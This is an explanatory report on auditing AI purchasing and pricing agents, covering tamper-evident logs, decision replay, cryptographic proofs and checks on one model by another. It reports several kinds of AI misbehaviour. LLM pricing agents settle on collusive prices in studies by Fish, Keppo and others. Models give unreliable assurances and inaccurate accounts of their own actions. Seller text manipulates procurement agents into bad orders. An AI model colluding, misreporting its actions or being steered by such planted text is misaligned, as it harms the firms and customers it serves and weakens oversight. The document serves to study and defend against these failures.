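Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted records at ten positions in a log of 10,000 records. Checking the hash chain alone revealed the tampering at nine positions, but not at the last record, because no later record contained its hash. They also split the log into two versions with the same beginning and different endings. Each version was consistent by itself, so they could detect the split only by comparing the log with a hash published elsewhere.

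### Merkle trees

Suppose a supplier wants to confirm that one order is in the retailer's log. With a hash chain, it would have to follow the chain from that order to the latest hash, which could mean processing millions of entries. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, shortened this work by adapting an older structure, the Merkle tree, to logs that keep growing. For a log of eight records, the software builds the tree as follows:

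1. It hashes each record, which gives h1 to h8.
2. It hashes neighbouring pairs together. The pair h1 and h2 gives h12, and the other pairs give h34, h56 and h78.
3. It hashes those in pairs, which gives h1234 and h5678.
4. It hashes the last two together. The result is the root, which the retailer gives to outsiders.

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the retailer sends the record and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The supplier hashes the record, combines the result with h4, then with h12, then with h5678, and compares the final hash with the root. It does not need to see any other record.

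Each time the log doubles in size, the proof needs one more hash. A billion is about 2³⁰, so proving that an entry belongs to a log of a billion entries takes about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. The pricing agent would take 19 months to produce that many. In a test log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach needed 3 KB for a proof, while a hash chain might have needed 800 MB.

With their tree, the retailer can also prove that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order. Without that proof, the retailer could show its supplier one history and its auditor another. Crosby and Wallach point out that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log, so somebody has to request the proofs and compare the roots.

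### Writing and publishing at machine speed

Crosby and Wallach's prototype recorded 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware produced the signatures. More recent systems are faster. Google's *Tessera v1.0 is here* reports that the company's open-source library for such logs writes more than 10,000 entries a second to an ordinary file system. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports over 130,000. The developers measured these rates themselves on different set-ups, so the figures do not show which system is best, but all of them far exceed the 20 or so entries a second that the retailer needs.

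The largest public use of Merkle trees is in logs of website certificates, which browsers use to confirm a site's identity. transparency.dev's *Introducing TesseraCT* gives the load on existing certificate logs as roughly 300 a second, 15 times what the retailer needs.

Agent Flight Recorder took about 48 microseconds to record a typical event, so the pricing agent's 20 entries per second would take about a millisecond to record. At 512 bytes each, they would fill about 885 MB a day, which is cheap to store. However, most of the test events were artificial, and real records may be longer.

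Bindschaedler and colleagues publish the roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. They project that publishing one root for every 100 entries would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost network built on Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. For the pricing agent, this would cost about $40 a day on the low-cost network or $119,000 a day on Ethereum.

A public blockchain is most useful when two firms have no intermediary they both trust. The retailer and a regular supplier could agree on a timestamping service when they sign their contract, or send each other their roots. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not compare their own method with these cheaper options. Whichever it chooses, the retailer should publish often, because an attacker can still rewrite entries made since the last published root. If the retailer publishes one root per 100 entries, about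 five seconds of price changes are exposed.

### Integrity, completeness and truth

A perfectly preserved log can still omit an action or describe it wrongly. These are different failures, and they need different evidence:

| Property | Meaning | What supports it | An illustrative failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has altered an entry | Hashes, with roots held outside the firm | Somebody changes a logged price from $19.00 to $23.50 |
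| Completeness | No action is missing | A single route for all actions, and comparison with outside records | An employee's script changes prices directly in the database |
| Truth | The entry matches what happened | Evidence from another source | The record gives a cost of $18.20, but the supplier charged $20.00 |

Hashing provides only integrity, so it cannot show that an entry is true or that every action was recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly list completeness as a non-goal of their design.

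A tamper-evident log can lose most of what it was supposed to record, even when no one is dishonest. In stress tests in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025), the system that the paper proposes lost almost no data, while other logging systems lost between 31% and 98% of theirs. The systems were recording operating-system events under very heavy load, so the results don't predict what would happen at 20 entries a second.

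The enforcement point can reduce this risk by numbering each request as soon as it arrives. If number 48,201,378 never appears in the log, something is missing. But a price change that bypassed the enforcement point never received a number, so the retailer also has to compare its log with records from elsewhere:

| Outside record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's own price history | Prices that changed without a log entry | Discount codes, if the shop records them separately |
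| Suppliers' order confirmations | Orders that somebody sent by another route | Orders to a supplier that the retailer does not know about |
| Bank statements | Payments to unexpected firms | Orders that are not yet due for payment |

For example, if the shop's history contains 864,003 price changes and the log contains 864,000, the retailer has at least three unlogged changes to investigate. It should match individual changes as well as totals, since a missing entry and a false one would cancel out in the totals. The price comparison can run every minute, but a bank statement may not reveal an order until a month later. Each outside record has to come from a system that neither the agent nor the enforcement point can edit.

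Truth is the hardest property to establish. If the enforcement point read an out-of-date cost for the kettle, the record accurately shows what the software read, but that cost is wrong. Only outside evidence, such as the supplier's invoice, can show that the floor should have been higher.

### Why the agent must not write the log

If the agent could write to the log, it could record an approval that nobody gave, and the hashes would preserve the false approval. Rhodes and Kang separate planning, approval, action and recording in Proof of Execution because otherwise the record "self-attests". The enforcement point should record the decision from the request it received and the outcome from the price database's reply.

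For a similar reason, an agent's explanation is poor evidence of what it did. A model-generated statement such as "I checked the cost and kept above the floor" can be wrong, as GPT-6.1 Astra's accounts of its own actions sometimes were in OpenAI's tests. The tool call and the database's reply show what happened even when the explanation is wrong.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their records because its form varies between providers, it may contain private information, and some providers' contracts may prohibit logging it. A retailer might still keep the model's explanations in a separate file as leads for an investigator. For example, if the pricing agent repeatedly mentioned a rival's sale that never happened, that would suggest a faulty data feed.

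The agent can sign its requests without access to the log. In AgentBound (Kaul et al.), the agent signs a receipt for each decision, and the enforcement service then adds its own signature, which covers the agent's. The agent's signature is evidence that the request came from the holder of the agent's key, which helps if somebody later claims that the enforcement service invented the request.

### Replaying every decision

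Because a band is a function of the action, the state and the time, a program can evaluate it again later and should get the same verdict. For each decision in the log, the program would:

1. find the mandate and the band that were in force at the recorded time
2. recalculate running totals and rates from the earlier entries
3. evaluate the band using the recorded action and costs
4. compare the new verdict with the recorded one
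5. confirm that the outcome matches the action that the enforcement point allowed

The program should look up the band in a separate register of versions, because the record may list the wrong one. Suppose a manager tightens the band at 14:00, creating version 42, but the enforcement point keeps using version 41 until 14:20. If the program replayed those decisions with version 41, it would find no errors. It needs version 42 to identify which of the 12,000 price changes should have had a different verdict.

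Recalculating the totals is equally important. In the earlier example of two orders that overspent one budget, each record would show a sufficient balance and a correct verdict. A program that adds up the orders itself would find the overspending.

Replay is fast enough to keep up with the agent. As an illustration, if each decision takes a millisecond to evaluate, one computer can replay a full day of price changes in about 14 minutes. The retailer could also run the program continuously, a few seconds behind the agent, and stop the agent when verdicts disagree.

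The replay program should be separate software from the enforcement point, preferably written by a different team. If both use the same code, a rounding error in the floor will produce the same wrong verdict twice. Neither program will detect a mistake in the band itself.

The retailer does not need to run the language model again, because the model's reasoning never affected the verdict. Rhodes and Kang aim to replay the whole execution, including its final result. This requires every input that influenced the agent, such as web pages and tool results, and software that always gives the same output for the same inputs. Many language models do not meet that condition in normal use.

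### What a sample can miss

Auditors of human work usually examine a sample. Suppose an auditor checks 3,000 random price changes from a day of 864,000 and finds no violations. If 0.1% of the day's changes were violations, a sample of that size would still contain none about 5% of the time. The auditor can therefore rule out only violation rates above about 0.1% at 95% confidence, so the day could still include about 864 unauthorised changes.

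In general, if an auditor checks *n* random records and finds no violations, the violation rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. To rule out more than ten violations a day, the auditor would have to examine about a quarter of all the records. If there is only one serious violation, a sample of 3,000 records has about a 0.35% chance of including it.

Replaying every decision removes this uncertainty for the limits a machine can evaluate, provided the log is complete and accurate. Sampling is still the practical way to test those two conditions. A person could compare the costs in 100 records a day with supplier invoices. If they found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, but cost errors tend to affect many records at once, so even a small sample has a good chance of finding a widespread fault.

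### What Proof of Execution proves

Proof of Execution combines many of these checks. Its validator takes the agent's contract, the signed record of events, and the saved inputs and software versions, then checks that:

1. a valid contract authorised the run from the start
2. an approval covering each action came before it
3. no recorded change followed a refusal
4. the chain of records is intact
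5. the saved inputs and versions match the hashes in the records

If all five checks pass, the system issues a signed certificate. Rhodes and Kang also prove a limit on how likely it is that a bad run could pass:

**chance of a false pass ≤ chance of breaking the cryptography + chance of an unrecorded action + chance of an undeclared input + chance of a clock fault**

The first term is tiny with modern cryptography. The other three depend on how well the firm runs its systems, and the paper gives no values for them. For example, if there were a 1% chance that somebody had used a forgotten database password to act without a record, the limit would be at least 1%, however strong the signatures were. The proof is useful because it identifies what the firm has to control, but it is not evidence that a particular firm controls it.

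*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) compares Proof of Execution with its own method and points out that the signed records come from a recorder that everyone has to trust. The gateway also signs the certificate with its own key, so the certificate gives little assurance to a supplier that doubts the gateway. The supplier would do better to obtain the records and run the validator itself, though it would still have to trust the recorder.

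Storage could also be a burden. Rhodes and Kang compressed a standard record of eight events to about 1.1 KB, which would add up to 950 MB a day if every price change produced one. The saved inputs are extra, and could take 10 to 100 times as much space for agents that read long documents. To check authority alone, the retailer could save only the values the band uses.

Proof of Execution is a sound plan for linking approval, action and record, and a small prototype shows that the overhead is manageable on one computer. The name is too strong, because the method proves only that a set of signed records is consistent. The firm still has to show that the records are complete and true.

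### Hardware attestation

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor then signs a hash of the program it loaded, a process called remote attestation. If the retailer publishes the code of its enforcement point, a supplier can compare the signed hash with a hash of the published code and confirm that the retailer was running that code and not a version with the checks removed.

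Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that this makes it harder to bypass the log without detection, although they have not yet built it into their system. Some risk would remain if an attacker stole the signing key or found a way to extract data from the protected area. Rhodes and Kang add that genuine code in a protected area can still take unauthorised actions. Attestation also can't show that the price database can't be accessed another way, or that the cost data were right.

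Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) cites CUSTOS, a 2020 logging system that used Intel's version of this hardware to record over a million events a second. CUSTOS slowed demanding workloads by 2% to 7%.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. Suppose a supplier wants to know that an order is within the retailer's weekly budget, which the retailer wants to keep private. The retailer could publish a sealed version of the budget, called a commitment, and prove that the order fits within the sealed amount.

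*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) proposes proofs that link the agent, the request, the circumstances and the policy. The supplier could check such a proof without repeating the agent's work, an advantage that *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) also emphasises. But the proof would not establish that the committed figure is right. It would still be valid if the retailer committed to a budget of $400,000 when the real one was $40,000.

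How long a proof takes to produce depends on how much it covers. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) estimates that a narrow check of whether two texts match closely enough takes well under a second to prove, compared with about 120 seconds for a system that proves a model's whole calculation. Comparing an order with a budget is also a narrow check.

Proving that a particular language model produced an output is much harder. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *Sable* (2026) give measurements for models of different sizes. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

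| Model | Time to produce the proof | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 104 seconds for 16 tokens | 32 processor threads (*Bits Under ZK-LLM*) |
| GPT-2 Large | 526 seconds for 16 tokens | 32 processor threads (*Bits Under ZK-LLM*) |
| Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one run | A system called zkLLM (*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | About 15 to 24 milliseconds per token | One recent graphics processor, with no private data hidden (*Sable*) |

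*The last row converts a published rate of 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token.*

These rows are not directly comparable, because the hardware and the statements proved differ. *Sable*, the newest, estimates that its system takes 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM, partly because of better hardware. It also reports that another new system, FlashProve, achieves a similar rate while hiding private data.

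Even at *Sable*'s rate, a 2,000-token pricing decision would take 31 to 48 seconds to prove. To keep up with ten changes a second, the retailer would need between 300 and 500 graphics processors (illustrative). It could prove a few disputed decisions afterwards, but not every price change at a reasonable cost.

*Towards Verifiable AI* describes a method that takes less computation. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, then, when asked, reveals only those along one path through the model. The client can verify them in about 12 milliseconds, with 3.4 MB of data. Checking one path gives less assurance than proving the whole calculation, but it could deter a provider from cheating if the client chooses the path unpredictably.

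The retailer rarely needs proof of a model's calculation to check that its agent acted within its authority, because whether a request falls within the retailer's band doesn't depend on which model made it. Such proof matters more if the retailer rents its agent and suspects that the vendor has substituted a cheaper model.

### Clocks

Several verdicts depend on time. If the enforcement point's clock is two seconds slow, the pricing agent can make about 20 changes after its mandate expires, and every record will show a time before the expiry. Replay will not reveal the mistake, because it uses the same recorded times.

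Clocks on different computers also differ. If the price database's clock is 300 milliseconds ahead of the enforcement point's, comparing their timestamps could put three price changes in the wrong order. Within one log, entry numbers are a more reliable guide to the sequence of events than timestamps. Between firms, a supplier's signed acknowledgement of a purchase order is stronger evidence of which event came first than timestamps from two unrelated clocks.

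Rhodes and Kang rely on the recorder's clock and require it never to run backwards. This keeps the records in order but doesn't make the time accurate, since a clock that is always an hour slow also meets the requirement. The retailer should regularly synchronise its clocks with an outside source, log any corrections and raise an alert when the difference exceeds a set limit. In Racioppi's Mandato design, an outside service also timestamps each batch of records. The timestamp shows that the records existed by that time, but not how much earlier the actions took place.

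### Keeping records without exposing them

The retailer has reasons to keep its records for years. In England, for example, a supplier usually has six years to sue for breach of contract. But the records also contain costs and suppliers' terms, which competitors would like to see. They also name the staff who approved actions, and privacy law may require the retailer to delete those names once it no longer needs them.

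Deleting an entry from a hash chain would look like tampering. Agent Flight Recorder therefore encrypts the full contents and stores them separately, putting only their hashes and a few basic details in the chain. The retailer can then delete the contents and leave the chain intact. If the retailer hashes a single value, such as a price, it should add a secret random number first. A price between $20.00 and $30.00 has only 1,001 possible values, so without the random number, anyone could hash them all and find the match.

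Each record has its own encryption key, which the software calculates from a key for the whole batch. An auditor investigating three orders can receive three keys and read nothing else. However, a court that obtains the batch key can read every record in the batch. To make a batch permanently unreadable, the retailer has to destroy the batch key and any master key that could recreate it, since deleting the individual keys would not be enough. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying these keys always satisfies European data protection law.

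Crosby and Wallach's alternative is for the firm and its auditors to agree in advance which events the firm may delete, such as price changes older than two years. The tree contains enough information to prove later that the firm deleted nothing else.

Once the contents are deleted, nobody can replay the decision, because a hash alone isn't enough to evaluate the band. The retailer should replay and reconcile each batch before deleting its contents, and keep the signed results. It should also keep any records that are part of an open dispute.

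## Actions that stay within the limits and are still wrong

Suppose the pricing agent raises the kettle's price to $27.00, the top of its free range, and leaves it there. Only one other online shop sells this kettle, and its agent has also stopped at $27.00. If the two shops were competing, the price would be about $24.00 (illustrative figures). The mandate is valid, the price is within the free range, the log is complete, and replaying the decision gives the same verdict.

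Checks on authority cannot find this problem, because the agent had the authority to charge $27.00. They also miss a purchase the procurement agent made because a seller misled it, and a series of individually sensible orders that leaves the retailer dependent on one supplier. To catch these, the retailer has to run other tests, such as measuring the profit the agent passed up or tracing the source of the information it relied on.

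### Pricing agents that settle on high prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of agents sell competing products for 300 periods. In each period, an agent set its price, then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit, but not how demand worked or that the rival was a program. The agents could not message each other, but each could leave notes for itself and see the last 100 periods.

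Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, using GPT-4. Each unit cost the seller $1.00. Two sellers competing in a single period would have charged $1.47, and a monopolist owning both would have charged $1.92. The average price was $1.69 with the prompt that mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. The other prompt, which repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, led to substantially higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

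Fish and colleagues found good evidence that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices. They went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopolist's markup. When the sentence was about undercutting instead, prices fell by about the same amount. These changes were small compared with the total effect.

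When they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the prompt that had led to higher prices, the average price was $1.79, 22% above the competitive level. More capable models have come out since, but the result suggests that the problem was not limited to GPT-4.

Sellers in real markets usually differ more than two copies of one agent do. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in a similar market, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Patient agents were instructed to value future profit, while short-sighted ones pursued immediate profit.

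| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on rivals' prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The problem therefore seems less likely with a kettle that dozens of shops sell than with a product that has two or three sellers. Using a larger or smaller model than a rival's did not help, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's price. The markets were simulated and had simple demand, so the percentages are not forecasts for a real shop.

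Buying agents can also hold prices down at a seller's expense. In a separate test by Fish and colleagues, two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, so competition should have pushed their bids up to that value. When the prompt stated that lower bids meant lower payments, the agents often bid well below the item's value, and their average profit was 11.5% of it. With a prompt that stressed winning, their average profit was 0.6%. Two retailers' procurement agents could similarly settle on a maximum price to pay a supplier, with every order inside both firms' limits.

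In the United States, firms that keep prices high just by watching one another are not breaking the law on that ground alone, because courts generally require evidence of an agreement. Messages between agents would look much more like an agreement. Fish and colleagues note that Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run businesses, reported in 2026 that models colluded when they had other ways to communicate. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers also colluded more when they could message each other, though they often earned less as a result.

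The retailer can enforce a rule against such messages by giving the pricing agent no tool that reaches a rival. Coordination through prices alone is harder to prevent. Asking the agent is no use, since GPT-4 gave Fish and colleagues an unreliable assurance that it would not help sellers collude. Reading the agent's reasoning is not enough either. Of the nine models studied in *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026), the one whose stated reasoning best matched how it set prices still kept them above the competitive level. Explicit prompts to avoid collusion may help somewhat, since agents responded to them in a test of GPT-5-mini by Keppo and colleagues, but the retailer cannot count on an agent to follow its prompt.

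A retailer may also not want to look, because the high prices are profitable. But ignorance may be a poor defence. Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Department of Justice, said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

### Testing a pricing agent by its regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test that needs only a seller's own records, not its source code or its rivals' cooperation. The test measures regret, which is how much more the seller would have earned had it charged other prices and everything else, including its rivals' prices, had stayed the same.

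Suppose the pricing agent charged $27.00 for the kettle in 100 periods and $24.00 in another 100, and each kettle cost $18.20:

| Price charged | Kettles sold per period | Profit per period | Best replacement | Profit with replacement | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $27.00 | 3 | $26.40 | $25.00, selling 5 | $34.00 | $7.60 |
| $24.00 | 6 | $34.80 | None better | $34.80 | $0 |

*Illustrative.*

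The average regret is $3.80 per period. A seller that competed for each sale would have cut its price after noticing that $25.00 earned more, while one that held back to avoid provoking its rival would have kept giving up $7.60 a period. Large regret that persists is therefore a warning sign. If every seller's regret shrinks towards zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller could gain by departing from the prices it chose.

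The test assesses each price separately because comparing the whole record with one fixed price can hide collusion. A seller might recognise customers with small budgets, offer them a low price, and charge everyone else a collusive one. The seller could earn more this way than with any single price, so the simpler comparison would show no regret, even though the seller would have earned even more by lowering only the high price.

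*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that a regulator could choose the simpler comparison. But *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proves that even without private information, two sellers can both pass that comparison while keeping prices too high for a substantial share of the time.

The test needs three records for each period: the price, the sales at that price, and the probability that the software would have chosen each other price. The retailer is unlikely to have the third. Nobody knows how many kettles would have sold at $25.00 while the price was $27.00, so the software has to try other prices at random occasionally. The auditor gives more weight to results from rarely chosen prices, so if the software picks $25.00 in one period out of 20, each sale at that price counts 20 times.

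The retailer could have its enforcement point occasionally replace the agent's price with a random one from the free range and record the probabilities. The random prices would cost some profit, and managers would have to accept that some prices were deliberately not the agent's choice.

The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. For *k* possible prices, a highest price *P*, a target regret *r*, a minimum probability *q* for each price and an error rate *α*, the number of periods that guarantees an accurate result is:

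**periods = 2 × ln(2*k*²/*α*) × (*kP*/*r*)² × (1/*q* + 1)²**

With five prices up to $27.00, a target of $1.00, a minimum probability of 5% and a 5% error rate, this comes to about 111 million periods (illustrative). Far fewer may be enough in practice, and the 2025 paper used a million in its simulations. But at four price changes a day, the retailer would need 685 years to collect a million periods for one kettle. Across a catalogue of 200,000 products, it would collect 111 million in about 139 days. However, the guarantee would not hold for the pooled records, because the theory covers one product with a fixed cost.

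A simpler experiment would be more practical. Each week, the retailer could choose 2,000 products at random, cut their prices slightly and compare their profit with that of similar products over the first day, before most rivals respond. If the cuts consistently raise profit, the agent has been setting prices too high to maximize the retailer's short-term profit, and the retailer should find out why. This experiment lacks the statistical guarantee of Hartline and colleagues' method, but it uses the same idea and would give an answer within weeks.

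Neither method proves collusion. An agent can have high regret because it is bad at pricing, and a seller can fail Hartline, Long and Zhang's test just because it tried too few other prices. The researchers accept this because algorithms that can pass already exist, so a regulator could reasonably require sellers to use one.

Passing is not proof of competition either. A regulator may not know a seller's costs, and a high price looks competitive if the cost could be high. In the 2025 simulations, two sellers using Q-learning, an older trial-and-error method, had costs of 0.10 and 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. They usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the highest competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. When the auditor used the true cost, the first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012, twice the example threshold of 0.006. If the auditor accepted that the seller's cost might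 be 0.30, the estimate fell to about 0.003 and the seller passed.

The retailer knows what it pays for kettles, so this gap is smaller when it tests itself, but others remain. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found correlated bids among agents that ran on the same model and did not communicate, and they argue that regret tests may not distinguish this from honest bidding. A fast retailer that always undercuts a slow rival would probably also pass a regret test, because it responds to each price in the most profitable way, even though this raises prices in Brown and MacKay's model.

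Eschenbaum and Meylahn suggest examining the pricing policy itself in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026). An auditor freezes the policy, queries its response to different prices, and looks for patterns of reward and punishment. In a preliminary draft, some of these patterns correlated strongly with excess profit among Q-learning agents. A language model would be harder to map this way, because its answers can vary and may depend on a long history.

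### When a seller shapes what the agent believes

An agent that buys things has to read what sellers write, and some of that text may be false or designed to steer it. Suppose the procurement agent means to order 150 kettles at $28.00, about four weeks' sales (illustrative figures). The supplier falsely warns on its page that the kettle will soon be unavailable for three months, so the agent orders 340 instead. The total of $9,520 is below the $10,000 limit and stock is low enough to justify a reorder, but the retailer has bought more than eight weeks' stock.

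The mandate gives no protection here because the agent chose to place the order and had valid authority to do so. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) studied this problem in AP2, Google's protocol for signed purchases. It found that the protocol's signatures protect a purchase once the agent has decided on it, but not the reasoning behind the decision. A manipulated agent can therefore produce a valid transaction that the user would not have wanted.

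*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about version 0.2, which fixed some earlier weaknesses. It covers four kinds of attacker and eleven places where they might interfere, and rates eight threats as high-risk. Aviv demonstrated all eight, along with defences, on a purpose-built test system because no complete public deployment was available. These tests show that the attacks are feasible, but not how often real buyers face them.

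The retailer can start by checking important claims against a source that the seller does not control. Its own sales records would show that 340 kettles were too many for a normal order. A fixed rule that sends any order above six weeks' sales to a buyer would have caught this one even if nobody detected the lie. If the seller claimed that a rival's kettle had been recalled, the retailer could check the official recall register. The agent should not be able to make an unusually large or irreversible purchase based only on a claim that no independent source can confirm.

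To detect a steadier influence, the retailer could remove promotional text from a random 5% of orders, so that the agent sees only each supplier's price, delivery date and technical specification. At 144 orders a day, this would produce about 200 such orders in four weeks. If one supplier wins 12% of these orders but 30% of the rest (illustrative figures), its text is probably affecting the agent's choices.

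That would be a reason to investigate, not proof of manipulation, because the text may contain useful facts, such as a longer guarantee. The trial would also miss a single successful deception, so the retailer has to rely on its limits and its right to cancel in that case. Human buyers can fall for the same tricks, but a seller who finds wording that works on one agent may be able to use it on every shop running the same model.

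### Permitted orders that add up to dependence

Suppose three suppliers sell the retailer's basic kettle, and one charges 50 cents less than the others. The procurement agent favors that supplier, and its share of orders grows from 40% to 90% over a year. The other two stop holding stock for the retailer because it rarely buys from them, and the first supplier then raises its price by $2.00. Every order was within the agent's limits and was the best available at the time, but together the orders led to the higher price.

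The retailer can detect this by measuring concentration, for example with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. Shares of 40%, 35% and 25% give an index of 0.345. Dividing one by the index gives the equivalent number of equal suppliers, here about 2.9. With shares of 90%, 6% and 4%, that number falls to about 1.2. Calculating the index weekly would show the trend long before any order looked unusual. The retailer would still need other records to learn that all three suppliers buy from the same factory.

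Deciding what to do about it is harder. To take illustrative figures, if the retailer sells 1,000 kettles a month, buying 300 of them from a more expensive supplier costs an extra $150 a month, or $1,800 a year. If the main supplier fails for a month and the second can provide half of the missing kettles, that saves $3,400 at a margin of $6.80 each. The second supplier is then worth keeping only if such failures happen more often than about once every two years. But if the second supplier also prevents the $2.00 price rise, it saves up to $24,000 a year. A buyer has little data for judging which of these is likely.

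Trials in which agents run businesses give some evidence about their judgement. Keppo and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Vend as a real case of an agent with authority to set prices. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic reported that Claude sold metal cubes below cost, let employees talk it into discounts, and lost money. A later phase with newer models and better tools did much better financially, but people could still persuade the agents to accept poor deals.

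A price floor and a cap on discounts would have prevented many of those early losses, so some of what looked like bad judgement came from a lack of simple limits. But choosing what to stock, or recognising that a friendly request is a bad deal, is harder to reduce to a limit. The trials were also small, and some customers enjoyed tricking the agent. Nor did the trials test dependence on a supplier, which may take months to develop and so might not show up in a short trial.

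### Whether one AI system can check another

Rules do not settle these questions well, and Catalini and colleagues warn that having a second model review the first one's decisions "manufactures false confidence", because models tend to share blind spots. Several measurements support the claim that models share blind spots.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models acting as judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. That sounds modest, but it made the ten judges worth only about 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for this is:

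**equivalent independent judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)**

Ten judges are therefore worth about 3.5 independent ones (10 ÷ 2.89). If the average correlation stayed the same, adding more judges would bring this number closer to 1 ÷ 0.21, so even a thousand would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Choosing a different kind of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were still correlated with those of models built specifically to make decisions.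 The data could not separate the possible causes, so some of these errors may reflect unclear instructions or disagreement among the people who supplied the correct answers.

The effect of shared errors depends on how often each model is wrong. The next table shows how often two models would both miss a bad order, if their errors had the correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured:

| Each model misses | Both miss, if errors were independent | Both miss, with correlation of 0.21 |
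|---|---|---|
| 17% | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.22% |

*Illustrative.*

A second model helps in every row. In the last one, it reduces misses from 1% to 0.22%. But a retailer that assumed independence would expect 0.01%, which is about 22 times too low. Catalini and colleagues are therefore right about the false confidence, but the second check is still useful. The correlation could also be much higher under manipulation, if both models read the same misleading page.

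The best reply to their warning is to vary the evidence and the method of checking, instead of just adding models. In the kettle order, sales records contradict the supplier's claim whether or not a model believes it. Persuasion cannot change a fixed rule on quantity. An outcome test, such as comparing profit after random price cuts, measures what happened regardless of anyone's opinion of the agent's reasoning. These checks can also fail, if the sales data are wrong or the rule is badly chosen, but they are less likely to fail when the model does.

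Where only a model can check the orders, the retailer can measure how much to trust it. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find shared mistakes. For instance, experienced buyers could label 200 past orders as good or bad, and the retailer could count the bad orders that both models approve. The results of those orders should already be known, so that the buyers don't rely only on first impressions. In Anthropic's comparison, people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did, so human checkers are not always better.

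### Whether authority can be made fully explicit

The case of the kettle suppliers raises a deeper disagreement about whether a firm can write down an agent's authority precisely enough for a program to decide every request. Designs such as Racioppi's Mandato and Kroehl's Agent Authorization Envelope are based on the view that it can. On this view, if an experienced buyer objects to a permitted order, the retailer should ask for the reason and turn it into a rule. For example, "We are too dependent on this supplier" becomes a 60% cap on that supplier's share of orders. A human buyer's authority, in this view, already consists of explicit limits, and anything beyond them is skill, which the firm can test separately.

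The opposing view is that some of a good buyer's knowledge cannot be written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". A buyer may distrust a supplier because its sales representative has become evasive, without being able to say exactly what changed. If asked for a rule, the buyer might give one that works for this supplier but not for the next. Likewise, the 60% limit would be too strict for a product that only one factory makes well, and too loose if the remaining suppliers were close to bankruptcy.

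Catalini and colleagues partly agree with both sides. They treat unmeasured experience as valuable and hard to replace, but they also expect experts to keep converting it into data that machines can learn from. They suggest that much of human intuition may be the processing of data that nobody has yet learned to compress. If so, the range of what a firm can make explicit will grow. That may not help a rule-based check, because a model trained on buyers' decisions might imitate their judgement without producing any rule that a person could read.

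Evidence from human procurement is also mixed. When officials had more discretion, prices were lower in Punjab but higher in Hungary. An unwritten judgement may reflect experience or favouritism, and an outsider often cannot tell which. Requiring officials to give reasons exposes some favouritism, but it also prevents some sound judgements that are hard to explain.

Each side is right about a different question. A firm can make permission fully explicit, because it decides what to permit and can refuse anything it did not list. It cannot ensure in the same way that every permitted action is wise. What remains in dispute is how many of the unwise ones it can learn to describe in advance, and the retailer could test this on its own orders:

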